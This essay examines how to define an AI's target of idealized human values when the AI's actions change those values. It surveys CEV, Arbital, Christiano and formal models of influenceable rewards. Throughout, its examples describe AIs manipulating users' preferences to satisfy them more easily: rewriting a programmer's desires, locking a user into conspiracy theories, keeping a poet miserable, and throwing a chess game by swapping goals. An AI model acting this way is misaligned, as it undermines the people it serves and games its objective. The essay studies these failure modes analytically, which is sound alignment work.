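# Extrapolating human values that the AI's own actions change

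## Idealized values as a target, and how an AI's choices can change them

Idealized values are what a person or group would want after a specified improvement, such as knowing more and reflecting for longer. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human preferences and values, have proposed them as the target for a very powerful AI, in place of what people say they want now. But such an AI would also change people. Residents of a city that an AI has rebuilt, or users who talk to it every day, may come to want different things, and may reach different conclusions even after ideal reflection. The standard for judging the AI's action then depends on which action it takes.

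The case for idealizing values starts from ordinary helpfulness. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man, Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond he wants. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Most people would say that Fred wants box B, without noticing that they had imagined what a better-informed Fred would choose.

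The same reasoning applies on a larger scale to moral mistakes. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which later restated Yudkowsky's proposal on the alignment wiki Arbital, asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. If they had programmed in their own ideals, they would have committed the future to glorious deaths in battle. People today can't be sure that their own ideals contain no comparable mistake. The article therefore argues for giving the AI a procedure for working out what people would want if they understood more, rather than a fixed list of goals.

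### What coherent extrapolated volition asks for

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on humanity's idealized values where these agree. Extrapolation is the procedure that takes people's actual minds as input and returns their idealized values.

Extrapolated people know more, as Fred does once he learns about box B. They also think faster or better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, given another week, find and prefer a simple one. They are closer to the people they wish they were. Here Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, when in fact he acts from a hatred that he himself thinks is no ground for killing. Reduce the hatred, and the plan would horrify him. Finally, they have grown up further in one another's company, because a Fred who did all his reflecting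 alone in a padded cell would miss the arguments and influences through which people improve each other. (Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should itself proceed as people would wish it to, which makes the definition refer to its own verdict.)

The AI then acts on what the extrapolated people agree about. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference among 60 percent, and Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create. Where nobody can predict what people would decide, the AI should leave the options open and wait. Yudkowsky used the word "muddle" for wants that contradict themselves. His example is a person who would not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Yudkowsky treats this as inconsistency, but it is also a small example of the problem discussed here, since what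 the person wants depends on what the helper does.

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose minds are the input to the extrapolation. For CEV, this is every human now alive. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that people with different interests could agree on, and adds that a base that is too narrow can correct itself. If humans would on reflection want to give animals or the dead a say, their extrapolated wishes will bring that about. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, finds this inadequate because animals and possible digital minds would count only as far as humans turned out to care about them. He would instead include all sentient beings in the base directly. He also explains that the improvements are made to detailed models of people's minds, not to their brains. Extrapolation therefore doesn't change people by itself,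 but the AI's later actions can.

Idealized values are a disputed target. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) questions the assumption that a hypothetical, tidied-up state reflects human values more truly than people's actual, messy preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also favors an idealized target, but objects that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires solving the whole extrapolation problem, and that a CEV-guided AI would deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves endorsed the deception. These are serious objections to idealizing, but it is a separate problem that an AI's actions can change the values it is trying to serve. That problem would remain even if extrapolation worked perfectly, and it would also arise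 for an AI that served people's plain preferences instead.

### From who counts to what they want

Democratic theory has a similar, well-known problem. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) defines the boundary problem as the question of who should have a say in a decision for it to count as democratic. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote a popular answer from the political scientist Robert Dahl, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. But who is affected often depends on what is decided. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, follows the philosopher Robert Goodin in considering a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only those actually affected should vote, nobody can tell whether that means A or B until the decision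 has been made. Goodin would instead give a vote to everyone the decision could possibly affect, and he accepts that virtually everyone in the world should then have a vote on virtually everything. Lagerspetz objects that the principle was supposed to draw boundaries, and that on this reading it no longer draws any.

An extrapolation base can shift in the same way. Moret considers an AI whose goal is to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. He points out that it could create a vast number of digital minds with simple, easily satisfied wishes, until those wishes outweighed everyone else's. He proposes that the AI consult, at each moment, only the beings that exist then.

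Suppose the same people are in the base whatever the AI does, with no births, deaths, arrivals or manufactured minds. Goodin's remedy then gives everyone a vote and can do no more. It is still open how each person would vote, because the AI's decision may change them. Even if the AI cannot add easily satisfied minds to the base, it may be able to make the people already there easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises that more than constantly encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and truly satisfied. This outcome might have horrified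 her when she gave the instruction.

Idealizing both Alices would remove some of the disagreement. If the later Alice is content only because she has lost sight of the risks, more knowledge will bring her back to the earlier Alice's view. But if the two differ in how much they care about a long life compared with an easy one, they can know every relevant fact and still disagree. The 2004 paper gives some reason to think that such differences could be large. In one passage, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could specify an AI, and Yudkowsky remarks that different possible histories of Fred would probably produce different AIs. If a single mind can develop in several ways, there is even less reason to expect convergence from minds that an AI has already changed in different ways.

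An AI's influence on human values need not be deliberate or dramatic. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a platform may learn which emotional states increase engagement, and an AI delegate may act on a person's stated objective while reducing her capacity to revise it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations enter its own future training data and make its users more alike. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, warns that a model talking with so many people at once could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its own views. This is a developer's stated concern, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that small influences on many people can add up. Much of this influence would look like success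 from the outside. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, observe that defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

### Two ways of going in a circle

Idealized values depend causally on an AI's action when the action changes people and so changes what the extrapolation returns. Let m(a) be people's minds after action a, and let E be the extrapolation procedure. Their idealized values are then E(m(a)). The action changes the input m(a) but not E.

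Definitional circularity arises in E itself when the definition of the extrapolation refers to what extrapolated people would choose. Defining the extrapolation then seems to require already knowing its result.

Causal dependence and circular definition can each occur without the other. If E is defined as ten more years of well-informed reflection, and that definition is never revised, nothing in it is circular, but an AI that changes people can still change the result. A cleaner definition therefore doesn't remove causal dependence. Keeping the AI away from people doesn't fix a circular definition either. A computer could work out people's idealized values and seal the answer in an envelope that nobody opens, so that it influences no one, but its definition of E would still be circular if E were "whatever procedure extrapolated people would choose".

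Yudkowsky conceded the causal problem from the start. He writes that CEV looks forward in time to find out whether people's past threatens parts of the future that they will value. But CEV's own output would be "one of the major forces shaping the future", and he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem" to prevent an infinite recursion. To choose an action, the AI has to predict what later people will value, but that prediction depends on which action it will choose. He offers no solution there, and elsewhere in the paper he allows that the problems he was still working on might be "impossible or ill-defined".

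The concession matters because CEV is meant to use its forecasts as a safeguard. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". An AI can prevent those later objections by choosing better rules, but also by producing people who do not mind bad ones.

Arbital also notes that one cannot simply ask an AI to predict what civilizations will think in a thousand years, because the AI itself affects this. Asking what they would think if the AI did nothing is no safer, since everyone might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. Arbital instead proposes specifying which kinds of change count as progress, such as learning new facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. This is a useful description of E, but it leaves open which minds E should start from. Arbital's phrase for the base, "currently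 existing humans", suggests people as they are when the AI starts work. A year later, the currently existing humans may be the same people, but with minds the AI has helped to form.

Part of the recursion is manageable if each option is a complete plan for everything the AI will do from now on. For each plan, the AI can predict the people who would result, extrapolate their values and record the result. This calculation ends if the list of plans is finite and E is not itself circular. Prediction in such depth may be far out of reach, and even a perfect predictor would finish with several sets of idealized values, one for the people each plan produces. These sets may conflict over which plan is best, and more prediction would not resolve that conflict.

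### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this situation, starting from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the AI takes action a in state s. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

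The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of reward parameters. Each parameter θ stands for a state of the person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and comes with its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule now covers the world and the mind together:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action affects both what happens next and how the person will evaluate it. The same step can score differently under R_θ and R_θ′.

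A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with R_θ, including steps at which the person is no longer in state θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. If one policy is optimal with respect to all of them, it is the natural choice, and changes in the person's values cause no dispute. In a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP, "do what is best by the person's values" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which values.

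In the model's first example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state of mind, Bob would want the AI never to show them, even if he became a believer. As a believer, he would want the AI always to show them, even if he stopped believing. Bob in his natural state scores the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. No policy is optimal by both sets of values, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

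Carroll and colleagues argue that nothing in the mathematics marks the believing Bob as a product of manipulation, although most readers will want to dismiss him as one. Intuitions can reverse when the numbers stay the same and the story changes. If reading lessons replace the conspiracy theories, for instance, the same model describes a reluctant pupil who ends up grateful. Counting θ as part of the state of the world doesn't help either. It would turn the model back into an ordinary MDP on paper, but someone must still choose whose reward function to use for scoring.

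In this model, θ describes people as they are. To apply it to idealized values, let R_θ be the score that a person in state θ would give after ideal reflection. Carroll and colleagues class CEV among the approaches that evaluate everything by one privileged parameter, θ*. That classification fits once someone has decided whose minds to extrapolate, and from what time. Until then, each state θ has its own idealized values, which can conflict just as the original values did.

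### A town under three policies

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose an AI must choose one of three policies for a town of 1,000 residents. Under N, it leaves the town alone. Under P, it turns the town into a busy arts city. Under Q, it immerses everyone in personalised virtual worlds. The same 1,000 people live there in every case. The numbers are made up, and higher is better.

| Whose idealized values give the score | N: leave alone | P: arts city | Q: virtual worlds |
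|---|---|---|---|
| Residents before the AI acts (starting values) | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Residents after N | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Residents after P | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Residents after Q | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a standard for judging policies, and each column is a policy. The 8 in the top row is the score the original residents would give the arts city after ideal reflection. The 3 in the row for P is the score the same people would give it after the arts city had changed them and they had then reflected just as carefully. The score a policy gets from the people it produces is where its row meets its column, which is 6 for N, 3 for P and 9 for Q.

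All the scores are taken after idealization, so the extrapolation has already corrected whatever it can. For the people in the last row, this means their liking for the virtual worlds doesn't depend on a fact they overlooked or an argument they never heard. The second row also differs from the first, since people change even when an AI leaves them alone.

In DR-MDP terms, this is a single decision with four values of θ, one for each row. It is normatively ambiguous because no column has the highest number in every row. The rival rules are different ways of using the table. We could judge policies by the top row, by the changed residents' scores, or by the row for N. We could also look for a policy that scores highest in its own row, or set the scores aside and ask how the residents came to change.

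Any rule that compares scores from different rows needs an extra assumption. Comparing 8 with 5 in the top row requires only the starting residents' own standard, but comparing the 9 that Q gets in the last row with the 6 that N gets in the second assumes that two differently shaped sets of values measure good and bad on a common scale.

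## Extrapolating from people as they were before the AI acted

The most direct way to avoid the circularity is to extrapolate from people's minds at some moment before the AI does anything, which we can call m₀. The AI then scores every action by E(m₀), the idealized values extrapolated from m₀. Unlike m(a), m₀ does not vary with the action, because the AI can't change the past. The AI may still change people a great deal, but it can't change the values used to evaluate those changes.

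A fixed standard also removes the AI's motive to replace people's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), imagines an AI with the instruction "Do what I want". It scores outcomes by how well they match what its programmer wants at the time. If he weakly wants X, 20 units of X are worth 20 points. If he strongly wants Y, 30 units of Y are worth 60. Only the thing he currently wants earns points. Suppose he starts out weakly wanting X, which is hard to get. The AI's best plan is to rewrite him so that he strongly wants Y, which could be something as easy to supply as iron atoms, and then make a lot of Y.

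Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can patch this design. If the designers cap how much the strength of a wish counts, the AI still prefers a programmer whose wishes it can satisfy with near certainty. If they forbid it to modify him, it can't talk to him, because talking would change him. If they ban particular methods, it has a reason to look for others. One reader of the post suggested what amounts to a fixed snapshot, holding what the programmer wants constant and letting the AI improve only what exists. The programmer had no use for iron atoms before the AI acted, so an AI that serves his original wants gains nothing by making him crave them.

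### Rightness as a fixed question

Yudkowsky's own answer goes further, because he thinks moral language already works this way. He compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first computes 2 + 3. The second computes "what does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" Any output from the second would be correct, because the question is about its own output. An AI that serves whatever its programmer wants, and can change what he wants, is like the second calculator.

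He argues that people are like the ordinary one. Someone deciding what to do asks what will keep her friends from harm, how everyone could have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things, rather than what she is going to decide. She couldn't write down the whole question she is asking. She may change her mind about her deepest values, and even about what counts as a moral argument, but all these changes come from a particular starting point.

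Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* turns this into a definition. For each person at a single moment, "right" refers to a logical constant, the result of running the extrapolation on that person's mind. Like the answer to a long sum, the constant has a definite value whether or not anyone has worked it out. Nobody can run the full extrapolation, so everyone is unsure what is right, but people can learn more about it. If a trustworthy AI told you that, after some thought, you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether eating cows is right.

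A person's brain determines which constant her word "right" refers to, but changing her brain does not change that constant. Arbital compares this to counting apples. If there are six apples on the table, a pill that makes you think there are seven does not add one. If counting had developed differently, and human brains computed something else when they looked at the table, they would be computing the answer to a different question, and there would still be six apples.

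If a pill made you think it right to murder children in secret, the murders would still be wrong on Arbital's account. You are asking now, before taking the pill, so "right" refers to the extrapolation of your mind as it is now, and under that extrapolation the murders are wrong. The pill would give you a mind that extrapolates to a different result, and your later self would want something other than what is right. It would be absurd to call the pill good on the grounds that you will murder children after taking it and that doing so will be right by then, because this argument switches from your present mind to your later one halfway through. A wrong act also stays wrong if an AI gets people to approve of it, whether with a pill or with persuasion so gentle that nobody notices.

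This account of the pill is convincing, but it proves less about AI than it seems to, because the constant belongs to a person *at a moment*. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether someone whose preferences later change meant something different by "I should" before and after the change, or was mistaken at one of the two times. Taken literally, Arbital's definition implies that she meant something different. The murderer who has swallowed the pill uses "right" for the extrapolation of his own mind, so he and his earlier self don't contradict each other. The definition gives an AI no reason to serve the earlier speaker instead of the later one.

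Another argument for extrapolating from people as they were before the AI acted is that the people deciding whether to switch it on can only ask what is right in their own sense of the word. To them, it would be odd to build a machine that serves whatever values it happens to leave people with. This gives the builders a good reason to extrapolate from people's values as they are at launch, but it gives the people who have to live with the results much less reason to agree. Builders whose minds an earlier AI had already altered could also make the same argument.

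### Designs that fix the input

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a goal precise. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines the right goal, instead of the goal itself. Christiano's version starts from a record of one person's mind. It defines how good an outcome is by the verdict she would eventually reach in a hypothetical setting, with a powerful computer to help her and enough time for her views to settle. The AI can estimate this verdict without anyone running the deliberation, much as one can estimate a sum without finishing it, and it acts on the estimate.

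Once someone makes the record, the input is fixed. The verdict follows from the record and the definition, so only the AI's estimate of the verdict can change. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without caveats. His *Indirect decision theory* uses the same idea in a simpler form, defining the value of a world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

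The AI still has one way to influence the verdict. The person in the hypothetical setting knows, or can guess, that an AI will act on her verdict. If she uses her computer to predict that AI and takes its predicted arguments or threats seriously, the AI could affect her verdict without ever interacting with her. To prevent this, she has to ignore any such prediction, so using a past date is not quite enough by itself to make the standard independent of the AI.

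Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) uses a past stretch of time instead of a recorded mind. Before the AI starts, a person receives a block of data as a question, works for a set period, and stores another block as the answer. The AI's goal refers to what the person would have answered if the first block had contained a different question. One hypothetical answer can supply the next hypothetical question, so many short intervals can add up to a long deliberation that ends in a way of scoring outcomes. What actually happened during the interval is fixed, including the person, the room and the rest of the world. The AI still has to find the two blocks in its model of the world, infer what the person was like, and compute the counterfactual answers, so this design relies less on a good brain record and more on the AI's model of the past.

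In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (short for precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from running by acting differently. Other animals might qualify, so the AI must pick out the precursors it is supposed to serve. It then infers what goals best explain their behavior and helps them achieve those goals. Which agents came before the AI and what they were like is fixed, but the AI has to work out who they were and what goals they had. Any idealizing happens in this inference, when the AI looks for the aims behind imperfect behavior without imagining people reflecting for years. PreDCA is therefore closer to serving people's actual starting values than the other two designs.

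Under any of these definitions, an AI can be wrong about its target but cannot change it. The definitions are therefore natural candidates for uninfluenceable learning, in which the conclusion depends only on facts that the learner cannot alter. An AI with such a target might still interfere with people.

### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues examine fixed standards in their DR-MDP model. The initial-reward objective scores every step by the reward function that the person had at the start, θ₀:

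U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

Here H is the number of steps. The privileged-reward objective is the same sum with a chosen parameter θ* in place of θ₀, and θ* need not be a state of mind that the person ever reaches. Extrapolating from m₀ is a case of this, where θ* comes from idealizing the starting state. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI with either objective can have an incentive to influence people, even though changing their values can't change the scoring.

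If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the AI starts, the best policy under the initial-reward objective is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he stops believing, the AI tries to convert him back, because the objective still scores every step by the values he held as a believer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that optimizes a user's initial preferences would encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he endorsed at the outset, even if he was bound to question them later. These are examples of lock-in, which entrenches the values held at one moment so that later, legitimate changes of mind have no effect. Others had used the term for whole societies under advanced AI, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person interacting with one system.

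They also describe an imaginary case based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot work together. The person's taste is a number θ between 0 and 1. On top of the game's score, he gets a bonus of θ for delivering an onion and 1 − θ for delivering a plate, and doing either job makes him like it more. A player who starts at θ = 0 cares only about plates and the score. After wandering to the far side of the kitchen, he is about to put an onion in a pot on his way back, because it takes little effort and will help the score. Doing so would raise his θ to ½, and he would then want to spend more time on onions. That would be a loss by his starting values, so the robot blocks his way to the pot. It prevents the experience that would have changed his taste, without deceiving or threatening him.

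As with Alice, idealization would settle the cases that rest on ignorance, which may include Bob's and the therapy patient's. It is harder to help the player in the kitchen this way, because he makes no factual mistake in caring only about plates. He lacks only the experience of doing something else. An extrapolation could include that experience, but there are many experiences he might have, and his tastes would depend on which ones were included.

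Yudkowsky himself raised the worry at the scale of a civilization, when he was considering whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before launching the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at it and return a single yes or no. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asks. Even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He is certain that something in a good future would horrify people today, because things will have got better.

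CEV addresses this by idealizing today's people before they judge. That should help, but the extrapolation would be very hard. To get an American of 1800 to accept the year 2000, it would have to reproduce in a model whatever effect two centuries of argument and living together had on real people.

### The ambition that makes a poet miserable

Lock-in keeps people as they were, but a fixed standard can also give an AI a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did live as a poet, he would hate it.

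In the formal version, Derek is either writing poetry or not, and is either ambitious or unhappy. At each step the AI can encourage him or do nothing. He starts out ambitious and not writing. Under the initial-reward objective, the best policy is to encourage him at every step, which makes him a poet and keeps him one. He then scores his life at −10 per step, or −500 after 50 steps. The AI still has no reason to stop, because it scores those steps by the reward function he had at the start, when he wanted to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues point out that the loss can be made arbitrarily large without changing the AI's choice.

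A second example, in the paper's appendix, shows the mechanism more plainly. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so to get him to drink two, the AI makes him aim for three by making him anxious about dehydration. He now scores 0 by his original standard but −5 by his new one, because he is still one unit short and is also worried. Carroll and colleagues admit that the story is implausible, but it is easy to think of real goals that a person can reach only by coming to care about them differently.

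A privileged-reward objective does no better if θ* represents the ambitious Derek's values, though the AI leaves him alone if θ* represents the unhappy Derek's. Someone must still decide which Derek's values to use. Idealizing the ambitious Derek helps if his ambition rests on a mistake, such as a belief that poets lead pleasant lives. But he wants to be a poet *even if* it doesn't make him happy, so learning that he would be unhappy may not change his mind.

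Helping such a man isn't obviously wrong. People take up hard vocations knowing what they involve, and their friends encourage them. Carroll and colleagues mark the AI's policy as undesirable, but add that this is a normative judgment readers may reject. The most troubling part is surely that the AI goes on encouraging Derek for the sake of the person he used to be, even once he is miserable and wants to stop.

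The town is in much the same position. A rule that uses only starting values chooses the arts city (P), which scores 8 in the top row of the table. But after ideal reflection, the city's residents give it only a 3 and rank it last among the policies.

### Can the starting values make room for revision?

Defenders of the position can reply that this objection takes too narrow a view of what people value at the start. Most people don't want their present opinions to govern the world forever, and they might want it even less after thinking it over. If idealized starting values include a wish to let later people change course, an AI that keeps those values as its fixed standard will still let them do so.

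Yudkowsky designed CEV with something like this in mind, and calls it an *initial* dynamic. Its purpose is to find out what arrangement people want, which may be quite different from CEV. If their extrapolated selves would prefer that nobody act on extrapolated wishes, the system replaces itself or shuts down. Arbital adds that if our descendants would predictably want something different in a million years, we ought to take that into account too.

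This reply answers the lock-in objection only for people who have the wish. The believing Bob doesn't have it, since he wants the theories shown to him whatever he later thinks. If a community regards its creed as closed to revision, and this attitude survives reflection, an AI faithful to the community's starting values would enforce the creed on the members' grandchildren. We may hope that ideal reflection makes everyone more modest than that, but this depends on what E returns, and fixing E's input doesn't guarantee it.

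The starting people must also specify in their wish which revisions count. If they tell the AI to do whatever people want later, the standard again depends on minds that the AI is changing, and the circularity returns. If they instead tell it to follow changes of mind that come from honest argument and experience, and to disregard any that it engineered, they avoid the circularity because their own conditions determine which changes count. But those conditions can then be revised only on terms that the starting people accept. For example, an American of 1800 could sincerely rule out any change of mind that came from living in what he regarded as a corrupt society.

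For the poet, the answer depends on Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that are not. If Derek wants to be a poet only while he still has that desire, an AI that serves his starting values will stop helping him become one when he loses it, or will predict the loss and never start. If he wants it regardless, the reply doesn't help him, and the AI will keep him working at poetry after he has stopped wanting to.

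The DR-MDP results don't fully test this reply, because the model's reward functions score actions and states of the world but cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people's reward functions evaluate such changes. If Derek could express a preference like "make me a poet, but not if I come to hate it", he might fare better than he does in their example.

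Suppose the AI in the town has another policy available, V, which builds the arts city but lets its residents vote after ten years on whether to keep it. The starting residents can foresee that the vote would go against the city. If they think people should be able to undo what an AI has done to their town, they might give V a 9, and the rule would choose it. If they think the later residents would be giving up something good, they might give it a 6, and the rule would still choose P. This is an improvement on a snapshot with no room for revision, but the starting residents still decide whether the later ones get a vote.

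### Which date to fix

"Before the AI acted" refers to a definite date only if there has never been another AI. Since Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, recommender systems and chatbots have had years to influence people. If the builders of a powerful new AI take their snapshot at launch, m₀ includes all of that influence, and the extrapolation treats it as part of who people are.

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 post asked him about an extreme case in which a hostile power reprograms everyone to like murder, both as killers and as victims. Should an AI follow people's earlier preferences and restore them? Should it follow the earlier preferences but leave people's minds alone, and stop the murders by force even though this would cause great distress? Or should it accept the new preferences and create more people to be murdered? One reader asked whether CEV would read humanity's values once, when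 the AI first starts, or keep updating its reading as humanity changes.

Another reader answered that the AI would act on the earlier morality, which might or might not call for undoing the change. That is right if the snapshot comes before the reprogramming, but if it comes afterwards, the AI will protect the murders. One participant said he would not take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously, and another replied that a time traveler from 1800 could say the same of modern arguments against slavery. The date of the snapshot can't distinguish these two cases, because any difference between them lies in how the values changed.

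An earlier date would avoid some of AI's influence, but there is less evidence about what people's minds were like twenty years ago, and going back would discard what they have honestly learned since. Advertising, propaganda and schooling had also influenced those earlier minds. Some people have never had a mind that AI had not influenced, such as a child who has talked to AI systems since she learned to speak. Choosing a date before AI would mean either leaving her out of the extrapolation base or imagining a version of her that never existed.

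The AI can also take a new snapshot of the person's values at every step. Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that replans continually and always scores the future by the person's current reward function. This helps Derek, the poet, because the AI encourages him while he is ambitious and stops once he is unhappy. But it keeps showing Bob conspiracy theories for as long as he believes them. Periodic retraining may fail for the same reason, since a person whose values the AI has locked in may ask to stay as he is.

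Frequent snapshots also weaken the argument for using a snapshot at all. If developers release a new AI every year and base its target on the people of that year, no AI can change its own target, but each can change its successor's. Over a few decades, the series could change human values in almost any way. An AI that aims for a good future by this year's values would even have a reason to shape next year's people, so that the next AI continues its work.

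In the town example, what happens to the arts city depends on the date chosen for the extrapolation. Suppose the first AI has built the city and a second AI arrives ten years later. The second AI keeps the city if it extrapolates from the original residents, but if it extrapolates from the residents it finds, it restores something as close as possible to the old town, which they prefer. In both cases, the second AI would be using people as they were before it acted.

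## Learning people's values without being able to steer them

An AI with a fixed target still has to learn what the target is, and it may be able to bias what it learns. Suppose an AI must serve the values that the town's residents had before it arrived, and it learns these by interviewing them. If it knows that residents praise quiet streets when interviewed outdoors and virtual worlds when interviewed in the rain, it can determine their answer by choosing which day to interview them. The original values haven't changed, but the AI acts on its estimate of them, which its choice of day has biased.

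Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can learn people's values without being able to steer them. They study an agent that learns its reward function while already pursuing it, and so can influence people's feedback to its own advantage.

### When a learner can steer its own conclusion

The agent takes an action, observes something, takes another action, and so on for a set number of rounds. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. A learning process, ρ, gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history, written P(R | h, ρ). For an AI that learns idealized values, each R would be one candidate for what people would want after ideal reflection. The agent doesn't know which environment μ it is in, but it starts with probabilities, ξ, for the possible ones. It then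 picks the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

The history h affects both the value R(h) that a given reward function assigns to it and the weight P(R | h, ρ) that the reward function receives. An agent can therefore raise V by producing good outcomes or by steering the learning process toward a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives these probabilities for each environment, and the process must agree with ordinary Bayesian inference about which environment the agent is in:

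P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's actions can bring it evidence about the right reward function, but they can't change what the right one is.

Being unriggable is a weaker property than being uninfluenceable. It concerns the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the expected value of this average is the same for all policies. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the expected conclusion in a direction it prefers. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because nobody can plan an honest inquiry whose expected result differs from what they already believe.

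### A child asks a parent about a career

To illustrate the definitions, Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks either the mother or the father and takes the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so the banker reward function R_B gives 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. In what follows, the learning process stays the same and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

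Suppose the child is sure that the parents agree, and thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely to be their answer. Then the process is uninfluenceable, because the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either parent.

Suppose instead that the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half from either parent, so the expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whomever the child asks, and the process is unriggable but still influenceable. In one of the possible environments, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of R_B while this environment is still possible, so η would have to assign R_B to it with certainty. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of R_D, so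 η would have to assign R_D to it with certainty. No η can do both, so the right career in this environment isn't settled until the child chooses which parent to ask.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. A child who maximizes reward will ask the mother and get 10 instead of 1.

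A riggable learner may even choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either reward function, asking her gives 9 under R_B and 0 under R_D, while asking the father gives 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D. The child still asks the mother, because 9 under R_B is more than 1 under R_D. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never picks a policy that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. They also show that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled so that an optimal agent does pick such a policy.

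### Throwing a game of chess

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally makes it want its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it will want its opponent to win. Whether or not it swaps, the agent is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

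The swap leaves the probability of each goal unchanged but pairs each goal with the situation where it is easiest to achieve. An AI could do something similar to a society by making the rich ambitious and the poor contented, while keeping the total number of ambitious and contented people the same.

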